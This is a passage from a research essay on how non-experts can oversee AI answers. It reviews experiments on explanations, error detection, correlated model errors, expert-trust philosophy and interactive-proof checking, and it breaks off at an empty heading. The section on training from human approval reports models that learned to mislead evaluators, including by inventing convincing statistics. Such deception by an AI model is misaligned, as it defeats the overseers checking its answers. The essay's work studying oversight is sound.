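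*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off earlier by asking 80 people to judge factual claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were true. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which had read relevant Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict 78% of the time. Others saw either two explanations, one for and one against the claim, or the Wikipedia passages themselves.

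| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74% overall, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse than with no help. They accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, about the same as on the exam problems. They would have scored higher, 78%, by always accepting its verdicts. Many said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the topic.

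Seeing both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to follow a right one. Given the figures in the table and ChatGPT's 78% success rate, their overall accuracy would be about 69%. The two-sided format produces more correct judgments than the single explanation only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. It may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

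The two-sided format works badly when the model can argue convincingly for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and correctly wrote that he was fifth when arguing against it. A reader who does not follow baseball has no way to choose between the two. Unlike advisers in a debate, the two sides did not reply to each other.

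ChatGPT occasionally failed to argue for the false side and reached the same verdict in both explanations, although it was told to argue for opposite ones. Participants cited this kind of agreement in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgments, and a reader can notice it without knowing the subject.

People who correctly rejected a single wrong explanation also relied most often on a contradiction. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant said that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

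People judged 73% of claims correctly with the Wikipedia passages, nearly the same as with the explanation, and the passages misled them much less when ChatGPT was wrong. However, people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

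### Problems that readers can follow

People do much better when they understand every step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems in school arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Some of the solutions contained one planted error. When the reasoning was presented as a plain step-by-step chain, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the error-free chains.

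A reader's report of an error therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 12. On the exam problems in Palod's study, participants who saw a raw chain rejected 46% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, a ratio of 1.8. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, since planted errors may be easier to see than a model's own mistakes, and participants judged the steps in one study and the answer in the other. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a chain's value depends heavily on whether the reader can check it.

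In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better display could help further. They gave 125 undergraduates school problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. One group read an ordinary chain of thought. The others used interactive versions of the same reasoning, which marked each quantity in its own colour and let the reader move through the solution one step at a time. One of these versions showed the reasoning as a graph, with quantities as nodes and calculations as the links between them.

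| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because every participant saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups, so a format could raise this score just by making people more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, since readers can't identify the faulty step through suspicion alone. The paper reports the same test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. This is almost certainly a copying mistake in at least two of the three cases, so the paper's claims of statistical significance need checking.

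Other attempts to add structure have been less successful. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the most popular format had the model write a plan before carrying it out. Participants found only 57.1% of the planted errors in this format, and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound solutions. The false alarms are weak evidence, because 7.7% and 19.2% probably correspond to only two and five people out of 26. Participants judged a format that breaks a problem into smaller ones to be the best for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms (20.8%).

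In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested people on mistakes a model had made itself. Eighty people recruited online each judged four solutions by Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong, to problems from the same collection of school problems that Zhou used. Some read a plain chain of thought, and others read an interactive version with self-contained steps they could click to see what each depended on. They rated the interactive version easier to use and more useful, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it and 68% with the plain chain, a difference that was not statistically significant.

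The scores are surprisingly low for school mathematics. One reason may be that Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of these problems, so the wrong solutions came from the few it fails to solve, and a problem that a capable model gets wrong may also mislead people. As models improve, human overseers will have fewer mistakes to catch, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder to spot.

The amount people had to read may explain why the interfaces had different effects. Zhou's versions changed only how the original reasoning was displayed, while Schröppel's had the model write out the context of every step, which made the responses about three times as long. An overseer may gain more from a clearer layout of the same steps than from extra explanation.

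### The errors people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which flaws readers notice without special knowledge. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's chain of thought and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

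| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Likelihood ratio of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 4.3 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 4.5 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and in this study could find an invented detail by looking at the picture. They can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Missing steps were also the most common kind of error Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six models. In a specialist subject, an overseer would probably be worse at spotting invented details too, because they have nothing like the picture to check them against.

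The researchers also varied how confident the chains sounded. Readers' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower when a chain used phrases such as "without doubt" than when its tone was neutral. The confident phrasing did not change how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model, so a survey of users' trust would not have shown the effect.

### Professionals reviewing an analysis

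Expertise in a neighbouring field does not solve the problem. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review a model's analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. The participants knew the business but had no professional experience of programming or data science. They saw only a description of the methods and results, not the model's code. The researchers had corrected this description by hand where it did not match the code.

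The conditions favoured careful reading. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Even so, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and every one of them missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. The researchers had checked the descriptions of the method against the code, so unfaithful descriptions cannot explain this result.

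In one task, the model had to find the combination of marketing and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only values already in the data, so it never tested whether the company should spend more on advertising than it had before. No participant objected, although noticing this problem requires no knowledge of statistics. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although accounting for holidays is basic knowledge in their profession. As in Park's experiment, people noticed explicit mistakes more readily than omissions.

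Participants did find some technical flaws. About 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved data science. But they also made mistaken criticisms. One participant wanted to use more of the data for testing the statistical model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice. Since every analysis contained at least one flaw, the study cannot show how often such reviewers would reject sound work.

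Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. They split each analysis into separate steps, and in half of the cases they also listed two alternatives to each of the model's choices. In one task, the model was asked how sales would change for prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only a single price. Eight of nine people noticed this simple flaw with separate steps, compared with five of ten in the original format. Only four of nine noticed it when the alternatives were added. On other tasks, people found more flaws with the alternatives than without them, though these flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Both results are tentative because there were only nine people per version.

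### Seeing the reasoning increases trust

A non-expert overseer may still have important information that the model lacks, such as how a patient behaved in the waiting room. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people neglect such information. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire 40 candidates, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20, the participants and the model both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the model did not have this score.

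In the second half, participants agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one, so the length of the reasoning made almost no difference. Participants made each decision once before seeing the advice, so they were not simply using the model to avoid thinking.

Access to the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people use less of what they know. Their measure somewhat exaggerates this effect because it subtracts accuracy in the first half from accuracy in the second. Reasoning also led people to follow the model more in the first half, which modestly improved their decisions and left less room for improvement later. The rise in agreement,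 about four decisions in 100, is the stronger finding, and it occurred when participants knew exactly what the model was missing.

Showing a system's thinking can also change people's opinion of it without changing its advice. In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people described a personal problem to a chatbot. Some saw a short statement for five seconds before the reply, for example that the chatbot aimed to draw on evidence and psychological research. They regarded this chatbot as competent and trustworthy, although its instructions for generating advice were the same whether or not it showed a statement.

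### Training on human approval

Training can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If raters approve of wrong answers because they look right, training makes such answers more likely too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing the same models before and after this kind of training.

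In one task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. That was too little time to read the passage properly, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. In the other task, students who had programmed in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

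| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, preferences from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the three models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but their correctness barely improved. A developer who relied on approval would have concluded that all three models had got better. When a model was trained on ratings from the same task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers about passages, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

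Before training, the models often revealed their errors by arguing for one answer and then switching to the other. After training, their arguments were more consistent, so readers without the relevant knowledge lost one of the few signs of error they could use. The models also invented more convincing evidence. One supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

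The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra errors did not come from carelessness.

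For mathematics and code, developers have since begun rewarding answers that a program can check, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests this should help. When they rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. However, this kind of reward requires an answer key or a complete set of tests, which developers do not have for many of the questions people take to specialists.

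Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains why readers found one-sided explanations so satisfying, but did not test this. Neither they nor Park, Lim or Schröppel compared a model before and after training, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the effect has grown or shrunk. The models that Wen trained had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. To find out how strongly current training affects readers, researchers would need to repeat the before-and-after comparison on a current model, with readers who cannot check its answers.

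## What grounds can a layperson have for trusting an argument they cannot follow?

In the exam experiment, readers who could not solve a problem learned little from the reasoning behind a model's answer. People who consult a doctor or a mechanic are in the same position, and they usually decide whether to trust the expert instead of trying to check the expert's reasoning. Philosophers have asked when such trust is rational, and their answers suggest what an overseer might look for besides a good argument.

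Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes that relativity is correct, though he doubts he could ever follow the mathematics. He argues that such beliefs are rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern whether the physicist has carried out the inquiry that the question requires, not the physics itself.

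Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who insists on it will replace an informed opinion with a crude one. A non-expert who overruled a leading model on GPQA would usually do the same. But Hardwig concedes that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking other doctors about a doctor helps, but the layperson then depends on their judgment.

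Hardwig's layperson cannot see the expert's inquiry. Patients, for example, rarely see a doctor consider three diagnoses and reject two. A chain of thought seems to show the inquiry, but a text that reads like one is only a weak reason to believe that it took place. Models can go on writing what looks like deliberation after settling on an answer, and they often leave out what influenced it.

### Judging the argument or the speaker

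In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig makes trust sound blinder than it has to be. He imagines a novice listening to two experts who disagree, and describes two ways their arguments could help the novice decide whom to believe. In direct justification, the novice accepts one expert's premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and believes it for that reason. In indirect justification, the novice cannot assess the premises but infers from how one expert argues that this expert knows more than the other.

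Direct justification is hard for a layperson to get. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and novices also struggle to judge whether the statements support the conclusion. In the argument that neon has the highest ionisation energy, every premise was true, but the premises did not support the conclusion.

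Goldman's main example of indirect justification is an expert who rebuts every point her opponent makes, while the opponent never rebuts hers. He considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign that she knows more. This sign depends on having a real opponent. In a chain of thought, the same model raises the objections and answers them, so a reader has no assurance that the objections are the strongest ones.

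Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A chain of thought supplies only the arguments. An overseer has to look elsewhere for the rest.

### Fluency in people and in models

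Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as another sign of expertise, though a much weaker one. Fluency is informative in people because they usually have to learn some quantum chemistry before they can talk easily about it. If 80% of competent speakers and 20% of incompetent ones sound fluent, the likelihood ratio is 4.

A language model learns to write like a chemist by predicting text that chemists wrote, and it can write that way even when its answer is wrong. If 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones sound fluent, then fluency multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.02. These figures are invented, but they fit Xiong's finding that wording is a poor guide to whether medical answers are right.

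Goldman also warns about skilled debaters and coached witnesses, citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer's argument that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Training on human approval similarly rewards a convincing manner, and Wen and colleagues found that this training led evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

#### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail can make an explanation more satisfying even when the detail explains nothing. Weisberg and colleagues showed this in 2008 by asking participants to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings from −3 to +3. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe and repeat the original experiment in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*.

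One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

All groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. In the original study, the average ratings were 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. But the 81 novices, and 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience, rated bad explanations higher when they included the neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

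Later results broadly support the effect but suggest it is modest. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, that found a mild but statistically clear effect among laypeople. Väth and colleagues' own online study of 430 people found that neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. Unlike the original study, it found no evidence that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

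The effect does not always appear. Väth and colleagues collected ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years, using only the example above and a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* reports that the related claim that pictures of brains are unusually persuasive has little empirical support.

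These experiments measured how satisfying people found explanations of results they had been told were real, so they do not show that jargon makes people accept wrong answers. They do suggest that readers need some expertise to discount irrelevant detail, which is a problem for an overseer reading a long technical chain. Length may add to the problem. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying, although other studies indicate that length alone does not explain why adding neuroscience makes an explanation more appealing.

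Readers who rely on cues about the source can miss even flaws that take no special knowledge to spot. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a fear of snakes is justified because it is traditional. The same fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI and 2.40 with no label. The label hardly affected ratings of the sound comments. At least in this setting, an AI label did not make readers more lenient towards bad arguments.

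### How much is agreement worth?

An overseer who cannot judge one model's argument might ask whether other models agree. Goldman explains when this helps with human experts. If expert X accepts a claim and expert Y then agrees,

odds after both = odds before × ratio for X × ratio for Y, given that X has accepted the claim.

The last ratio is how often Y agrees with X when the claim is true, divided by how often Y agrees with X when it is false. For a guru's blind follower, who always agrees, the ratio is 1, so a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Y's agreement adds support for the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

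Models can behave partly like followers even without copying one another, because they learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of test results and 60% on another, roughly double or more what the baselines predicted. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

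Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models whether simple claims were true. They express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are how often each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the models' written verdicts, ρ averaged about 0.25.

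Suppose that two models each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One model's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. If the models' errors are independent, the second model's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25 on both true and false claims, the share of false claims that both models accept rises from 4% to 8%, and the second acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 2.3. Starting from 50%, one acceptance raises confidence to 82%, and a second raises it to 95% if the errors are independent or 91% if they are correlated.

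A second model is still useful in this example, but each further one adds less. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with rough numerical estimates. Errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.591, and *n* estimates with correlation *r* are worth

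*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65. Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong in the same way.

Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using probes, simple classifiers that judge claims true or false from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

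A layperson can detect some shared errors without knowing the subject. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The overseer can count the six contradictions but not the other four errors, which look like confident agreement on the truth. This method reveals less as the models become more consistent.

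### Interests and incentives

Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably prefer an expert with no stake in the answer. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader who understands none of the pharmacology can still use information about sponsorship.

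The closest equivalent for a model is what its developer rewarded in training. The overseer has more reason to discount persuasiveness if the reward came from human raters than if a program checked the answers. Goldman adds that a bias is hardest for novices to detect when a whole field has it, because the other experts they consult share it. Consulting a second model has the same weakness if its developer used a similar reward.

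Unlike patients with their doctors, developers can choose what a model is rewarded for. In his essay *Human arguments and AI control*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines experts who care about neither the truth nor the user consulting them, such as finance professionals "helping" a consumer choose an investment. The user has little time and minimal knowledge and controls only the experts' incentives, but wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they did care. One approach is to ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive.

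Christiano leaves open whether any arrangement achieves this. He proposes testing it with people by giving a judge a hard question from an unfamiliar field and comparing the judge's answer with the one the experts would have given. Even a success might not carry over to AI. Human experts may follow the norms of polite discussion even when breaking them would help them, or may simply be bad at deception. AI systems may also think in less familiar ways, which worries him more than their greater capability. His essay shows that a reader who treats an explanation as help is assuming it is honest, which it need not be if it was selected only for being compelling.

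### What a track record can show

Other people's appraisals of an expert ultimately depend on someone having measured the expert's performance. Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and explains how a novice can assess a track record without understanding the field. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer knows something about eclipses, without learning how she makes the predictions. A novice can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether the repairs work.

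A model's track record in the right domain can be far more informative than its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are 26 to 1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and about 1 to 2 on the professional documents of GDP.pdf, a difference of a factor of about 50. The two tests apply different standards, so this factor is only a rough guide. But in the false-trust experiment, learning that a reader had accepted an answer after seeing the raw chain multiplied the odds that it was correct by only 1.4.

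A model's high score on one test can be a misleading guide to how well it does other kinds of work. A person's degree in chemistry suggests a range of related skills, and Goldman thinks novices may also infer that people trained by proven experts are competent. A model's abilities are harder to predict from a single credential, and an earlier version's record does not automatically apply to a new one.

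The length of the record also matters. If a model has answered 50 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. Ruling out rare misconduct requires a much longer record. Showing with the same confidence that sabotage occurs less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 clean cases.

The record may also fail when the problems change, as it did when Puduppully and colleagues gave their small model longer problems than it had trained on. Automatic exposure on a camera usually works but can fail in snow, and experienced photographers know when to override it. A layperson overseeing a model may be unable to tell that a biochemistry question is of a kind where the model's record no longer applies.

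Some tasks never produce a score that a layperson could use. One recovery proves little about a drug, because the patient might have recovered without it, so Goldman compares treated cases with untreated ones. Nobody can make that comparison for a unique decision, or wait 50 years for a policy's result. Recording user satisfaction does not solve the problem, because approval can rise when correctness does not, as it did in Wen's experiments.

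Even a good track record gives every answer in the domain the same probability of being right. An overseer who knows that a model is right 96% of the time has reason to trust its answers in general, but cannot use the record to identify the 4% to reject.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An overseer needs some way to check a model's answers to pick out individual mistakes. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions about particular cases only by helping people check the answers. They focus on complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

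In their example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. Solutions to many hard mathematical problems are also much easier to check than to find.

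If the AI draws an illegal route, the person still does not know whether a legal one exists. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit does not answer it, but the shortest routes to all three would.

Most explanations in earlier studies highlighted the words or numbers that had most influenced the AI, for example in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They gave the person nothing like the route. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. The explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and the remaining three did, but the person and AI did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could have known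 the results when they did so.

They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If an AI guesses a route and then draws it, the drawing misrepresents how the AI found the answer but still lets the person check it. A faithful explanation may be no help if, for example, it consists of thousands of numerical weights. This seems correct for an overseer who wants to know only whether an answer is right, but it does not apply to one looking for misconduct, who needs to know what the model was doing.

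A checkable explanation can make even a poor adviser useful. In one of their examples, an AI is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. They solve the remaining problems themselves. One does so with 80% accuracy and reaches 82% overall, while the other does so with 50% accuracy and reaches 55%. By the same arithmetic, someone who could never solve the problems alone would reach only 10%, because they could reject the AI's wrong answers but not replace them.

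People also have to use the opportunity to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 participants to test when people do so. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Fok and Weld cite this work in support of their thesis, but it is also evidence against the pessimistic view that people inevitably defer to an AI that explains itself.

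Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Without the route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Showing the route made no clear difference at either size, but on mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced the share of wrong suggestions people accepted. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too.

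The other studies fit the same account. Explanations reduced this overreliance more when they were easier to check, for example when they highlighted a route instead of giving written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers. Participants were willing to give up more money for an explanation on harder mazes.

On this account, people have less reason to check a model's answers as the model improves. A check that catches half of all errors finds a mistake in one answer out of ten if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but in only one out of fifty if it is wrong 4% of the time. To remain worthwhile, the check must then take less effort or the stakes must be higher.

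The mazes were also unusually easy for the reader to check, because the researchers made every wrong route cross a wall, and everyone knows that a route may not do that. Fok and Weld accept that verification always requires some knowledge of what a solution looks like. In a quantum chemistry derivation, an illegal step may look exactly like a legal one to someone who does not know the rules.

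## Can an argument be checked piece by piece without mastering it?

Errors in most arguments are harder to see than the error in a maze route that crosses a wall. An overseer may still be able to break a long argument into small questions, check the answers to a few of them, and draw a conclusion about the whole. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied when this works, including cases where the adviser supplying the answers is dishonest.

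### Questioning a prover at random

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with little computing power that a statement is true. The standard definition given in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) lets the verifier use randomness. If the verifier picks its questions at random, a dishonest prover cannot prepare for only the ones it will face.

Two error rates describe how well such a procedure works. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true claim, and a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even when the prover is trying to deceive. Repeating the check can make soundness errors very rare. If a false claim survives one random check at most half the time, it survives 23 such checks less than once in eight million reviews.

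An overseer who knows how often a procedure accepts true claims and false claims can calculate how strongly an acceptance supports a claim. If the procedure accepts at least 90% of true claims and at most 4% of false ones, it is at least 22 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. This likelihood ratio was 1.4 for the readers of raw chains in the exam experiment. The ratio of at least 22 comes from the design of the questions, so it holds even for a prover with no track record.

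### When the verifier is a person

Classical theory treats the verifier as a program that makes no mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human verifier who sometimes makes them. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks one at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If Lee gives the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing the two entries with the original records exposes the conflict, whatever the model says about it.

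The organiser accepts the schedule only if it passes a set number of checks, *n*, and rejects it at the first failure. Three quantities determine the error rates:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes one check that the reviewer does correctly;
- *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer does a check correctly;
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

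If these stay the same throughout the review, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ.

Both formulas describe the worst case. In the first, every mistake lets a false claim pass, and in the second, every mistake gets a true claim rejected.

Suppose the schedule has ten requirements and breaks one of them. A random check then misses the conflict 90% of the time. A reviewer who makes no mistakes needs 29 independent checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. A reviewer who makes mistakes on 2% of checks gets all 29 right only about 56% of the time, and any mistake could lead them to reject a schedule that has no conflict. Mistakes can also let a conflict through, so this reviewer needs a thirtieth check to get below 5%, which lowers the 56% to 55%.

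Checking each of the ten requirements once would be better than drawing them at random. A broken requirement would go unnoticed only if the reviewer made a mistake checking it, and a sound schedule would pass at least 82% of the time. The problem with random draws gets worse as the list grows. For 100 requirements and a reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that 332 random checks would be needed, and hardly any sound schedule would pass that many.

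### A check that catches an error anywhere

Random checking pays off when a single check has a good chance of exposing an error wherever it is. The matrix test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does this. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones by hand is slow and error-prone. Suppose a model claims that

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (2 0 / 1 3), and AB = C = (4 6 / 10 13),

where the slash separates the rows. The last number should be 12. To test the claim without multiplying A by B:

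1. Pick a random column of zeros and ones, for example (0, 1).
2. Multiply B by it, which gives (0, 3).
3. Multiply A by the result, which gives (6, 12).
4. Multiply C by the original column, which gives (6, 13).
5. Compare the last two results. They differ, so the claim is false.

The column (1, 1) also exposes the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not. In general, a wrong matrix passes at most half the time, because whatever the other entries of the random column are, at most one of the two possible values for the entry that multiplies the wrong number lets the matrix pass.

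The table compares the three reviews for a reviewer who errs on 2% of checks, assuming that the model always answers adequately.

| Review | Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Likelihood ratio of acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from ten requirements | 30 | 4.5% | 55% | 12 |
| Each of ten requirements once | 10 | 2% | 82% | 41 |
| Freivalds's test | 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 26 |

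Freivalds's test also saves work, and the saving grows with matrix size. For two 20-by-20 matrices, five tests take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for multiplying them directly. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, five tests take less than a sixtieth of the work of direct multiplication. The reviewer needs only arithmetic and does not have to know what the matrices represent.

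### Limits of the guarantee

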